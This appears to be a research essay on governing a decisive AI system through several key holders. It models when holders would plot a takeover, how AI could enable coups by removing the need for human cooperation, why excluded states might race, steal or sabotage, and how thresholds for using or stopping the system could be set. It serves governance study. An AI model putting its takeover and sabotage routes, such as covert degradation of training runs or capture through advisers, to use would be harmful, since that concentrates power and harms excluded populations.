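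| Rule | Gain to each plotter if the plot succeeds | Chance of success above which plotting pays |
|---|---|---|
| 3-of-5 | 67% | 60% |
| 10-of-15 | 50% | 67% |
| 4-of-5 | 25% | 80% |
| 13-of-15 | 15% | 87% |
| 5-of-5 | none | never |

With a decisive system, s would be close to 1 almost by definition, so in this model only unanimity is safe.

Patience can make key holders more likely to plot against the others. Suppose each plotter loses 0.5 in the struggle at the start. Under a 3-of-5 rule with s = 0.8, plotting raises a holder's expected yearly benefit from 0.2 to about 0.267. These gains outweigh the initial loss only if the discount factor δ is above 0.87, so holders attack if they plan for decades but not if they care mostly about the next few years.

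McBride and Skaperdas (2009), in *Conflict, Settlement, and the Shadow of the Future*, found this reversal in a general model of wars and lawsuits. It requires that rivals cannot sign binding long-term contracts to disarm and that a fight changes their relative strength for a long time. Fighting is then an investment, because the winner no longer has to pay for an armed peace. In their experiment, people could settle for a certain payment or gamble on a conflict, and they chose conflict more often when the game was likely to continue. The stakes were small, so the experiment is better evidence for the model's logic than for how heads of government would behave. In an earlier model, from Skaperdas and Syropoulos's *Can the shadow of the future harm cooperation?* (1996), rivals waste more on conflict when their resources could grow faster and when conflict is more effective. A decisive AI system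 would probably increase both.

Fear also makes a plot more attractive. Suppose a holder thinks that if it refuses to join, there is an even chance that the plotters will recruit someone else and go ahead. If it refuses and the plot fails or never happens, it keeps its usual fifth. Joining is then the better choice once the plot's chance of success exceeds 46%, rather than 60%. Even a holder with no wish to rule might join to avoid becoming a victim.

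The model leaves out several reasons for restraint. A state that already receives a fifth of an enormous benefit may not much want a third. If its satisfaction rises only with the square root of its share, a takeover under a 3-of-5 rule must have a 77% chance of success to be worth attempting, up from 60%. Leaders may also think a takeover is wrong, or expect their own citizens to resist it. These motives could be strong, but if a group of key holders relies on them to prevent a takeover, its voting rule adds little protection.

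### Whom the plotters would leave out

The political scientist William Riker proposed in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that participants form coalitions only as large as they believe they need to win. This size principle, reproduced in Principia Cybernetica Web's *Size Principle*, applies when one side's gain is the other's loss, members can pay each other, and they are rational and well informed. Under a 3-of-5 rule, three plotters who split the gains equally would get a third each, and admitting a fourth would cut each share to a quarter.

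Critics have disputed Riker's mathematics, and real coalitions often include spare members in case someone defects. Joint control of AI also produces gains for everyone, so it only partly fits his assumptions, though a contest over who rules fits them better than most politics does. Raising the threshold makes a plot harder to assemble, and Riker's principle implies that it also reduces the number of victims and therefore how much can be taken from them.

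Plotters also have to worry about each other. *Coalition Formation in Political Games* (Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin, 2006) shows that under simple majority rule, a ruling group of two is generally unstable, while a group of three can last. One member of a pair is usually a little stronger and can remove the other. Any two members of a trio could remove the third, but the weaker of the two refuses because it would be removed next.

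The same reasoning sometimes works against the most powerful member. Suppose A, B, C and D have power of 3, 4, 5 and 10, and a majority of the total can remove the others. D could later remove anyone who sided with it, because it would have more than half the power in any group it formed with one or two of the others. A, B and C together have 12 of the 22, so they can remove D and then safely stay together. A leading state with 45% of the votes could be in D's position, which is one reason for it to insist on holding a majority.

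By this logic, groups of four, five or six holders with nearly equal power are unstable, because three members can always remove the rest and then trust each other. A group of seven is stable. That result depends on everyone looking several moves ahead and on the survivors continuing to decide by majority, but the survivors could change the rule. Three plotters, for example, could reset the system's lock to require all three keys, so that none of them could betray the others through the system. Technology that protects holders from one another would also help conspirators trust each other.

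### Small groups collude, large groups fall under someone's control

Requiring several key holders to agree, or even all of them, protects only the holders. If all five members of a club agree to take something from the rest of the world, none of them is harmed, so none has a selfish reason to refuse. The closest comparison is a cartel of companies that overcharges its customers.

Suppose n firms share a monopoly profit of 1 a year. A firm that undercuts the others takes the whole profit for one year, and a price war then leaves nothing for anyone. Keeping the cartel going is worth (1/n) ÷ (1 − δ) to each firm, where δ is the value today of 1 received next year, so the cartel holds only if δ is at least 1 − 1/n. This threshold is 0.5 for two firms, 0.8 for five and 0.93 for fifteen. *Two Are Few and Four Are Many* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2004) found that laboratory markets with two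 sellers sometimes colluded, while those with four or five did not.

A firm can betray its cartel by quietly cutting its price, but a single key holder can do nothing with one key. The extra temptation to cheat that breaks up large cartels would therefore be weaker among key holders. Larger groups would still find it harder to agree on how to divide the spoils and to keep the plan secret.

Large groups are also vulnerable because rich states can buy small states' votes and bloc voting reduces the number of independent decisions. Selectorate theory, which the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three co-authors set out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), helps explain which groups are cheapest to buy.

 

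According to *Policy failure and political survival*, a leader who needs only a few supporters to stay in power rewards them privately at the expense of public goods. If 100 units of spending must satisfy five people, each can have 20. If it must satisfy five million, each share is too small to matter, and the leader does better to spend the money on something everyone can use. Supporters are also more loyal when a leader can choose replacements from a large pool, because they fear being left out of the next coalition. A dominant state that could influence which of 193 countries got the next seats on a council might therefore need to spend little to keep its supporters loyal.

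A dominant member may not even need votes to control decisions. In *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar imagines a council that runs all American AI development. An invented company, Apex, holds three of the nine seats and also supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. Over several years, the advice steers every major decision Apex's way without anyone seizing power. The story is an illustration, not a forecast, but it shows a weakness that counting keys would miss. Qureshi's summary of an interview with Hadshar adds that people gradually losing the ability to understand events could be as dangerous as a deliberate power grab.

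### Fewer people to persuade

Meeting the threshold has never been enough by itself to take over a state. In August 1991 the Soviet vice-president, prime minister, defence minister, interior minister and KGB chief declared a state of emergency. They held nearly every formal power that mattered, but officers refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days.

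Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argued in 2025 that advanced AI could remove this protection. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* summarises their argument that even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers, which spreads power through society. If AI systems could do those jobs and obeyed a few leaders, the leaders would need the consent of far fewer people. Strikes would lose their force, and the leaders could eventually replace their own supporters too. A plot by key holders would then need few people beyond the threshold number of key holders.

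Later work applies this to existing institutions. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* warns that as AI replaces officials, nobody will be left to refuse or delay unlawful orders. A LessWrong post also called *Extreme power concentration* points out that democracies prevent coups mainly through legitimacy, scattered vetoes and professional norms, all of which depend on a usurper needing many people's cooperation.

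The argument depends on how much work AI has taken over by the time of the plot. If armies, factories and power stations still need large human staffs, people can still block a plot by refusing to take part. Hadshar lists other developments that might keep power spread out, including strong competition between developers and wide access to capable models. Key holders could also keep refusal effective by requiring that certain orders be carried out by people outside their group, though this would be slower.

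### Rules and rivals as safeguards

A model specification could forbid the system from serving a single person or state. Forethought recommends requiring AI systems to follow the law and refuse to help with coups, and having several independent groups test whether they comply. But a ban on loyalty to one party would not cover three holders acting together against two others. The specification would also have to forbid any action that coerces a holder or removes its key without its consent. This is difficult because the group may need to expel a member that really has cheated, and plotters would accuse their victims of cheating.

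The holders can also rewrite the rules. Forethought admits that a powerful leader might remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but argues that some are hard for one person to remove and that leaders may never consider a takeover if no clear opportunity arises. It adds that even powerful leaders have reason to support protections while they don't know who would benefit from a coup. This is a good argument for agreeing on the rules before anyone knows which holders would be in the winning group.

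Key holders with opposed interests are a stronger safeguard, because they have selfish reasons to refuse to collude. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two blocs that distrust each other could each build one of two security processors for the same AI chip, which would lock down if the processors disagreed. Each processor would guard against a hidden weakness in the other. Countries outside the blocs could also trust the chip, but only if they trusted the blocs not to collude.

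Rivalry between key holders can fail to protect outsiders. Two rivals may disagree about how to divide things between themselves, but both gain from a deal at outsiders' expense. Outsiders are protected only if at least one holder whose consent is necessary also loses when outsiders lose.

### Rotation and open records

Rotating key holders gives them less time to conspire and makes bribing them less worthwhile, but it also gives them more reason to plot as their terms end. For a holder in a 3-of-5 group with one year left and a discount factor of δ = 0.9, cooperating is worth 0.2. A successful plot by three holders would give each a third of the benefit forever, worth 3.33, so plotting is worthwhile if it has more than a 6% chance of success. If former holders kept their share of the benefits permanently, that threshold would return to 60%, its level without rotation. Rotating the officials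 who use a state's key is therefore safer than rotating the states, provided that the benefits go to the state.

Staff and outside observers can expose a plot if they can see what the holders are doing. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a specialised internal audit, legal protection for whistleblowers, and a dissent channel in which a representative speaks for anyone who wants to stay anonymous. *The Digital Gorilla* (2026) recommends public reports on governments' use of AI and independent boards that can revoke permission for that use. But records can't reverse a completed takeover, so they are useful only if the system must publish certain orders and wait before carrying them out, so that others can respond while they still have the power to.

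Openness may also help conspirators monitor each other. In 1993 Denmark's competition authority began publishing the prices that concrete suppliers charged, hoping to increase competition. Prices rose 15 to 20% within a year, probably because each firm could now see whether its rivals were undercutting it. Key holders might publish what the system does while keeping individual votes secret, but citizens would then find it harder to hold their own governments to account.

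### Expiry dates

An expiry date would force the holders to renegotiate their first bargain. Forethought argues that designing a good world government is very hard and that people will do it better after more thought and with the help of advanced AI. An expiry date would also limit how long a bad coalition can benefit from the original rules.

What happens when the terms expire matters as much as the expiry date. If the old terms continue until everyone agrees on new ones, the holders they favour can refuse to negotiate. If the system stops, any holder whose consent is needed can demand concessions for restarting it. A reasonable compromise is to let the system continue routine services, such as medical research, but block new uses of force until the holders agree on new terms.

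An upcoming renegotiation can provoke a plot. If a holder in the 3-of-5 group expects its share to fall from 0.2 to 0.1, the minimum chance of success that makes a plot worthwhile falls from 60% to 30%. The United States accepted a smaller vote in Intelsat, but it had no means of removing the other members and little to gain from doing so.

Holders may also renew temporary powers out of habit. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 gave sixteen surveillance provisions an expiry date, and in 2006 Congress made fourteen of them permanent. Building an expiry date into the AI system would prevent this only if the holders could not change it. Even then, the weapons and factories the system had produced would remain after its mandate ended. The renegotiation therefore needs to happen before the system becomes decisive, and nobody can be sure in advance when that will be.

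### How independent the candidates really are

The safeguards work better if each key holder would judge a proposed abuse independently. The ranking below, from most to least independent, is a judgement based on who would have to agree and what ties them together.

| Roster | Who would have to agree to an abuse | What ties them together |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens chosen by lot | 67 people on a panel of 100, under a two-thirds rule | The same briefing and advisers |
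| All states | 107 governments under a double majority, perhaps in a few blocs | Aid, trade and regional loyalties |
| Great powers with vetoes | Two or five governments | Alliances among some members, and shared interests against outsiders |
| A leading state and its allies | The United States and five allies, if the founders' rule applies | Dependence on American protection |
| Frontier developers | Three or four companies | One host government, shared suppliers and investors |
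| Shareholders | One or two voting blocs | Founders' control and the same host government |

People chosen by lot rank first because they begin with no common employer or patron. That ranking is fragile, since a single supplier of information could influence all of them within days. Great powers rank third because two leaders could settle a deal against outsiders in one meeting. They might deserve a higher place, since neither Washington nor Beijing can give the other orders or easily buy its consent.

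If the key holders included two rival powers and a citizens' panel, and an action against outsiders needed the consent of all three, plotters would have to win over governments that distrust each other as well as dozens of people who would not share in the gains. The panel would protect outsiders only if the powers could not choose its members, write its briefing or change the rule that requires its consent.

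## Why excluded states might build a rival system

A state without a key has to trust whatever safeguards restrain the key holders. Even if two rival powers and a citizens' panel must all consent to an attack on outsiders, the state can't be sure this rule will last. If its doubts are strong enough, it may try to build a decisive system of its own.

### An excluded state's choice

The inequality below is a simplified illustration with invented numbers. Suppose the key holders promise an excluded state benefits worth B and keep their promises with probability t. If they break them, they do the state harm D. A state that doesn't build a rival system therefore has an expected net benefit of tB − (1 − t)D.

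A state that does build one gives up the benefits and pays a cost C, which includes any sanctions. It succeeds with probability s. Its own system is then worth V and also protects it from the key holders. If it fails, it is as exposed to them as before. It can expect sV − C − (1 − s)(1 − t)D, so building is the better choice if

sV + s(1 − t)D > C + tB.

Let s = 0.2, V = 100, D = 200, C = 20 and B = 30. If the state thinks the promises have a 90% chance of lasting (t = 0.9), the left side is 20 + 4 = 24 and the right side is 20 + 27 = 47, so it refrains. At t = 0.3, the left side is 20 + 28 = 48 and the right side is 20 + 9 = 29, so it builds. The holders could still persuade it to refrain at that level of trust, but they would have to raise the benefits from 30 to more than 93, because the state discounts everything they offer by 70%.

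The trust they need also depends on how likely the rival is to succeed:

| Chance of success (s) | Trust (t) below which the state builds |
|---|---|
| 5% | It never builds |
| 10% | 20% |
| 20% | 57% |
| 30% | 78% |
| 50% | It builds unless it is certain |

A weak state will not build a rival system, even if it expects the worst from whoever controls the decisive one, because its project would probably fail. A state with an even chance of success will build one unless it completely trusts those in control. Their promises therefore have the least effect on the states most able to compete.

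The inequality leaves out theft, sabotage and war. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, suggest that a state with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. An excluded state with nuclear weapons could therefore be dangerous even if it is unlikely to build a rival system.

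### What the race models show

A state can also raise its chance of winning the race by cutting corners on safety. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this as a race between n teams. Each team has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest value of skill minus safety builds AI first. Its system works with a probability equal to its safety level, and otherwise there is a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If e is 1, a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster.

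When no team knows any team's skill, including its own, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), capped at 1. The chance of disaster is 1 minus that level. The table gives this chance for μ = 1, along with the result when every team knows everyone's skill.

| Enmity | Teams | Chance of disaster, skills unknown | Chance of disaster, skills known to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% |
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% |
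| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 42% |

Bringing a competitor into a joint project removes a team from the race, and giving it a share of the benefits lowers its enmity. Both changes make the race safer in this table. In a third version, where each team knows only its own skill, extra teams can reduce the risk if skill matters much more than risk-taking. In that case only unskilled teams cut corners, and they rarely win.

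The model does not cover whether an excluded state would enter the race, since every team is already in it. It also implies that disaster is least likely when nobody knows how capable anyone is, which is awkward for the case for openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes a later model by Fudenberg and Koh (2026) that points the other way. In that model, two firms choose how fast to advance under a shared danger. They race perpetually if the risk is low but not if it is high, and they find it harder to hold back together if they can hide their capabilities. The two results are compatible. Knowing that a rival is close tempts a team to take risks when nobody can agree to slow down, but an agreement to slow down requires each side to see what the other is doing.

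*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a 2026 preprint by Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, models two states of unequal ability that can either race or pause. It assumes that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, a figure based on surveys of experts, and allows the harm from a catastrophe to exceed the value of winning. Both states pause out of self-interest if that harm is large enough, and both race if it is small. In some cases in between, each would pause if it trusted the other to do the same.

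The case they call "Subversion" best fits an excluded state. The leader fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway, so it pauses, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. Suppose the laggard has a 10% chance of winning safely if it pauses and a 30% chance of winning if it races, but a 15% risk that its system causes a catastrophe if it races and wins. If losing is worth nothing to it, racing is the better choice unless it thinks a catastrophe would be more than about 3.4 times as bad as a safe victory would be good. Cautious key holders might therefore make a rival more likely if they slow down without bringing the laggard into the agreement.

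Neither of these models has more than two players. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also assumes two equal players and leaves out smaller states that might take part. None of these models describes several governments sharing one system while others decide whether to compete with it, so the best evidence about excluded states comes from nuclear history.

### Why states built their own bombs

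Britain lost its place in the American nuclear programme when Congress ended cooperation in 1946. Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin afterwards told colleagues that Britain needed a bomb with a Union Jack on it, so that no American would talk down to his successors as the US Secretary of State had just talked to him. Britain also feared having to face the Soviet Union alone. In 1949 the two governments discussed merging their programmes, with the United States making the bombs and storing some in Britain. The talks collapsed early in 1950, when the physicist Klaus Fuchs confessed to spying for the Soviet Union. A secure role in a joint programme might well have limited Britain's own. Instead, the British programme helped restore close cooperation, which the United States resumed in 1958, a year after the first British hydrogen bomb tests.

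In September 1958, while France was building a nuclear bomb, Charles de Gaulle proposed that France, Britain and the United States jointly decide questions of world security, including any use of nuclear weapons. President Eisenhower declined. But the French government had already ordered a test for early 1960, and de Gaulle did not offer to cancel it. He doubted that an American president would sacrifice New York to save Paris, and a French vote in Washington could not have removed that doubt. France would probably have built the bomb even if Eisenhower had agreed.

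China began its nuclear weapons programme in January 1955, after American nuclear threats in the Korean War and during a crisis over islands near Taiwan. The Soviet Union agreed in 1957 to supply a sample bomb. In 1958 it proposed a joint submarine fleet, which Mao Zedong angrily refused because he thought it would give Moscow control of China's coast. He wanted protection from both superpowers, and a minority share in a force run by one of them would not have provided it. The Soviet Union went back on its agreement to supply the bomb in 1959, and China tested its own in 1964.

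India wanted protection from China, which had defeated it in a border war in 1962. After China's nuclear test, Indian diplomats sought a security guarantee from the nuclear powers but could not get one they trusted. India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. A reliable guarantee in the 1960s might have delayed that test. By 1998, when it complained of "nuclear apartheid", India also wanted equal status, which recognition as a nuclear power could have provided. Probably no seat would have persuaded India to give up its weapons.

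### The bargain in the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept inspections. In return they got a right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb in the 1970s, but nine have it today.

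The treaty was not the only reason. West Germany, Japan and South Korea also had American protection, which made exclusion less dangerous for them, and the United States pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon weapons programmes. Nuclear powers also deterred each other, so a small state could look to one for help against another. If one group controlled a decisive AI system, no outside power would be left to offer such help. The harm D in the inequality would therefore be greater for an excluded state than it was for most members of the treaty.

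A government deciding how much to trust the holders of a decisive system would surely also consider how nuclear powers have treated states that gave up weapons. In 1994 Ukraine agreed to hand over the Soviet warheads on its territory, and Russia, Britain and the United States promised to respect its borders. Ukraine did not have operational control of the warheads, so it gave up less than a working arsenal. But Russia broke its promise when it seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022.

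The treaty allows a member to withdraw with three months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends a similar clause, with four months' notice, for an agreement between China and NATO members. A single state outside the agreement might obtain enough chips for a frontier training run and start building a data centre. The fastest such project so far took about four months, so members would have time to resume their own work and stay ahead, but this could undo the agreement.

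### How practical a rival is now

Finke estimates that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If automation made American AI research ten times faster, that gap would grow to nearly six years of progress at the old pace. China's chance of success therefore depends on beginning to automate research at about the same time or slowing the Americans down.

Other states could start from open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimated in October 2025 that these matched the best closed models after about three months on average. A government could run such a model on its own computers without anyone's permission. But it would depend on developers continuing to release their best models, and they would have good reasons to stop as those models approached decisive capability.

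An excluded state could also take a shortcut by stealing a model. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (2025) that China could very probably steal an American model if it wanted to. Belfield noted in 2024 that no AI company met the third of the research organisation RAND's five security levels, the level meant to stop cybercriminals and insiders. A thief would still need chips to run many copies of the model and to train its successor.

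Chips are the main obstacle to building a rival system for everyone except the United States and China. Belfield counts one to three companies at many steps of the AI supply chain, but 6 to 59 manufacturers of each nuclear-related product under export controls. In 2024 he estimated that a frontier training run in 2030 could need tens of millions of chips as powerful as Nvidia's H100. Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade if present trends continue.

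Middle powers' plans are much smaller. In February 2025 the European Commission announced a €20 billion fund for "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. That October, Nvidia said it would supply more than 260,000 chips to South Korea's government and companies. Both plans rely on an American supplier that needs Washington's permission to export, so they can't make a government independent of the United States.

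Forethought imagines democracies threatening to build an "Airbus for AGI", a joint project that would compete with the American one. Its members might also buy as many chips as they could and offer them only to an international project. The threat could help them negotiate a better deal, and Forethought thinks they could carry it out if AI progress were slow enough. Airbus took about three decades to overtake Boeing in deliveries. For now, only China has a realistic chance of building a rival on its own. Other excluded states could do more damage by stealing or sabotaging a system than by building one. Even a rival as unsuccessful as Intersputnik could be dangerous if its builders skipped safety tests to catch up.

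### Paying states to stay out

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews recent treaty proposals, which rely mainly on benefit sharing and trade limits to persuade states outside the frontier to join. Forethought's Intelsat plan combines the two. Countries in "good standing", which stay out of the race, would receive a share of the equity, cheap but restricted access to the project's AI, the right to trade in AI products, and a promise that members will not use AI to violate their sovereignty.

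The project would divide half of qualifying states' 10% equity stake equally among them and the other half by population. If all 193 UN members qualified and the project paid out $1 trillion a year in dividends, a country of 30 million people would get about $440 million, or $15 per person. Tuvalu would get about $26,000 per person. The money could transform a very small country, but it would hardly sway a state with any chance of building a rival. Access to medicines or other products that the system invents might be worth far more than the dividend.

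Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States might reassure its adversaries, give two reasons why outsiders would doubt the promise about sovereignty. First, a penalty large enough to deter a government today might seem trivial once it has a decisive advantage, so an aggressive government could make friendly promises and wait. Second, governments change, and a leader who means the promise may have a successor who does not. American voters also might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, particularly if the country gained from it.

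Patell and Guest suggest several ways of making the promise more believable, including writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into model specifications. More ambitious steps would make an attack difficult or impossible even for a government that wanted to carry one out, but some of these depend on technology that does not exist. They also point out that complete trust may be unnecessary, because an adversary that doubts a decisive advantage is possible, or expects to catch up later, needs only enough reassurance to refrain from attacking in the meantime. In the example above, that would mean raising t from 0.3 to 0.57.

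A shared system would protect excluded states from a change of leadership better than a national one. If five governments must consent to an attack, an election in one country changes only one key holder. But the five could still all benefit at outsiders' expense. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), which discusses benefit sharing as a way to reduce racing, assumes that commitments to share would have to be soft because hard ones are "likely technically infeasible". If that is right, outsiders would always depend partly on the key holders' goodwill.

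### Giving them a real vote

Unlike payments, a vote gives a state a way to refuse. If a state can block any use of the system against itself, its safety depends on whether the locks work, not on the other holders' goodwill. A vote that never changes the result would not help, so China would gain very little security from its 20% share in Bostrom's model.

Nuclear history suggests that even a real vote may not satisfy a state. France wanted both a say in American decisions and its own bomb, and Mao refused a joint fleet with the Soviet Union because he was unsure who would command it. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, though its seat would have carried no veto over the punishment of violators. These states wanted protection that no partner could withdraw. A share in one decisive AI system can provide this only if the state also believes that no partner is secretly building another,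 so inspections matter as much as votes.

If twenty states each had a veto and independently used it one time in ten, they would block 88% of needed actions. The holders can therefore offer a real veto to only a few outsiders, and it makes sense to choose those most able to build a rival or wreck the system.

### Cutting rivals off

Holders can instead make a rival harder to build. Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency certified that the state regulated frontier AI properly. Members would begin with a registry of numbered chips, then add random audits, and later build controls into the chips. Under Forethought's plan, members would bar countries not in good standing from all AI-related trade, and the Netherlands and other suppliers would agree not to sell those countries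 chips or equipment.

An embargo is attractive because it can deter a state even when that state trusts the holders very little. At t = 0.3, halving the state's chance of success from 0.2 to 0.1 reduces the left side of the inequality from 48 to 24, which is below 29, so the state refrains from building. But an embargo can also destroy what trust is left, and once t falls below 0.2, the state builds even with a 0.1 chance of success.

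Trade exclusion had mixed results against India. After India's 1974 nuclear test, exporting countries formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sales of nuclear technology. India's civilian nuclear industry suffered, but India continued its weapons work, tested again in 1998, and received an exemption from the group in 2008. Chips are harder to replace than most nuclear equipment because so few companies make the best ones. But an embargo gives China a strong reason to develop its own. Once it did, the threat of an embargo would no longer restrain China, its main target, but the embargo would still harm weaker states that could never have built a rival system.

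### The threat of sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think states will prevent a monopoly by threatening to sabotage any attempt at one. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state that saw a rival trying to gain dominance would start with espionage and covert sabotage, such as secretly degrading a training run. It could then move to open cyberattacks on data centres and their power supply, and finally to missiles. Burying a data centre to protect it would take three to five times as long as building a normal one, and spies could still reach it.

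This threat also works against a shared system. Hendrycks and colleagues oppose any single project that seeks a monopoly, and they mention an international consortium like the one in the Baruch Plan as a variant of such a project. If a group of democracies left China out, China could threaten the group's data centres just as it could threaten purely American ones. An excluded power that can carry out such a threat already has something like a key to stop the system, although using it might start a war.

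Wildeford and Delaney argue that sabotage is a much weaker deterrent than nuclear retaliation. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, so it is unclear which advance would justify an attack. Rivals may not see what happens inside a data centre, and the developer might rebuild after an attack. A state might also fear retaliation. In 2018 the United States declared that it might answer a sufficiently damaging non-nuclear attack with nuclear weapons, so China's leaders might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

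Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the clearest line is fully automated AI research, which in most projections would take months or years to produce superintelligence, long enough for rivals to notice and act. They add that deterrence often works without precise limits. For example, no one has tested exactly how destructive a cyberattack on the American power grid would have to be to provoke a nuclear response. They also argue that, unlike nuclear retaliation, sabotage is meant to stop a project before it succeeds, and the means of sabotage don't need to survive a first strike. This answers the comparison with nuclear deterrence well, but it doesn't resolve the fear of escalation.

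MIRI's *Refining MAIM* notes that the argument assumes states can monitor AI progress and intervene early enough to prevent smarter-than-human systems. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts that mutual deterrence could slow both sides, but doubts whether states should pursue it in most circumstances, partly because it risks military escalation. Sabotage has also sometimes backfired. After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein expanded a secret weapons programme that the Gulf War later interrupted.

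Other researchers would rather make a rival's lead less frightening. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Frelinger and Mueller's *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (2026) also emphasises resilience, so that a state need not join an all-out race. In the inequality, resilience reduces D, the harm that the holders could do. If D fell from 200 to 50, the example state would build only if t were below 0.25. This approach works best before anyone has a decisive system, because such a system by definition overcomes others' defences.

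### Which roster leaves the fewest capable states outside?

Capable states fall into three groups. The United States and China could build a decisive system soon. Seven others have nuclear weapons and might attack such a system: Russia, Britain, France, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Five more places are essential to the chip supply chain: Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The table shows how many in each group would have no key.

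| Roster | Likely builders outside | Other nuclear-armed states outside | Chip suppliers outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| Five permanent Security Council members | 0 | 4 | 5 |
| Forethought's nine founders | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| American developers or their shareholders | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| All UN members, if all joined | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Including every UN member would leave out only Taiwan. However, the United States would probably stay out, as it did with the seabed treaty, which would leave the strongest AI builder outside the system. Citizens' panels could represent people in every country, but a government without a key of its own might still feel excluded.

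A middle course would be to give keys to ten states: the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, India, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Suppose every use of the system needed the consent of the United States, China and six of the other eight. If each state independently refused a needed action one time in ten, 22% of needed actions would be blocked, compared with 19% if only the United States and China held keys. If those two each refused four times in ten and the others still refused one time in ten, adding the other eight would raise the blocked share only from 64% to 65%. The extra members would therefore rarely hold up a needed action, at least if they don't all follow a bloc.

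Pakistan, Israel, North Korea and Taiwan would still have no key. Beijing would almost certainly refuse Taiwan a seat, though Taiwan's chip factories would remain essential. India's key would alarm Pakistan, whose main rival would gain a share in something far more powerful than Pakistan's nuclear weapons. Pakistan could not build a decisive system, so it would care less about benefits and a share of the votes than about a guarantee that the group would never use the system on India's behalf.

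## Separate keys for using, stopping and changing the system

The ten-state group would need the United States, China and six of the other eight members to agree before it used the system, but it does not have to apply that rule to every decision. Switching the system off for a week usually does far less damage than ordering it to disarm a country, so the group could let a few members order a temporary shutdown and still require nearly all of them to approve disarming a country.

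### Three decisions, three thresholds

The table applies the threshold formulas to five holders who each make the wrong choice one time in ten and take a day on average to reply.

| Decision | Rule | Wrong decision passes | Needed decision fails | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the system | 2-of-5 | 0.08 | 0.0005 | 0.45 days |
| Use it for something irreversible | 4-of-5 | 0.0005 | 0.08 | 1.3 days |
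| Change the model specification | 5-of-5 | 0.00001 | 0.41 | 2.3 days |

If a 3-of-5 rule applied to everything, each kind of error would have a probability of about 0.009. Separate rules make a wrongful use nearly 19 times less likely, but the group needlessly stops the system about one time in twelve.

Stopping the system should never take more holders than blocking a use does. If a task needs four approvals out of five, two refusals can block it. But if stopping took three holders, two who changed their minds after the task began could not stop it. In the ten-state group, the recommended rule would let the United States or China stop the system alone, or any three of the other states stop it together, and the chance of a needless stop would be 22%.

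Requiring all five holders to agree before the specification can be changed blocks two in five needed changes. That is tolerable only because two holders can switch off a system with a dangerous fault while all five argue about how to fix it. But the same two could keep it off until the others accepted an amendment those two wanted.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, also sets different rules for starting and stopping large training runs. American and Chinese inspectors must both approve a run, but the technical body can pause one by itself if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities. Read literally, each government's veto over the technical body would let that government cancel a pause that affected its own company.

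### A holder who keeps pressing stop

Suppose any holder can stop the system alone, restarting it takes four of the five, and E wants the project to fail. The other four must all agree to restart it, which takes two days on average and fails 34% of the time. E can then stop it again within minutes. The project hardly ever runs, and E can demand almost anything for leaving it alone.

Under a 2-of-5 stopping rule, E needs an accomplice. If each of the other four holders would wrongly agree one time in ten, E succeeds in 34% of attempts, so the protection is fairly weak. A 3-of-5 rule cuts this to 5%, but two holders who could have prevented a task can't stop it once it has started. E need not be hostile itself, because an outsider could bribe, threaten or hack it. If the system guards the holders' power grids, the outsider could use E to get the system switched off on the morning of an attack.

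Limiting how long a stop can last is better than requiring more holders to agree to it. A single holder might be able to stop the system for three days, once every 90 days. A hostile holder could then stop the project for 3% of the time, and five hostile holders for 17%. A second holder could extend the stop to 30 days, and a majority could extend it further. When a stop ran out, ordinary work would resume, but the disputed task would need four new approvals.

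A stop also need not turn everything off. Aarne and Petrie describe baseline rules that chips could revert to when their current rules expire. These rules might still allow most uses except AI research and development, so a stop would do less harm and be less useful for blackmail. Aarne and Petrie warn that this would be technically very hard in early versions.

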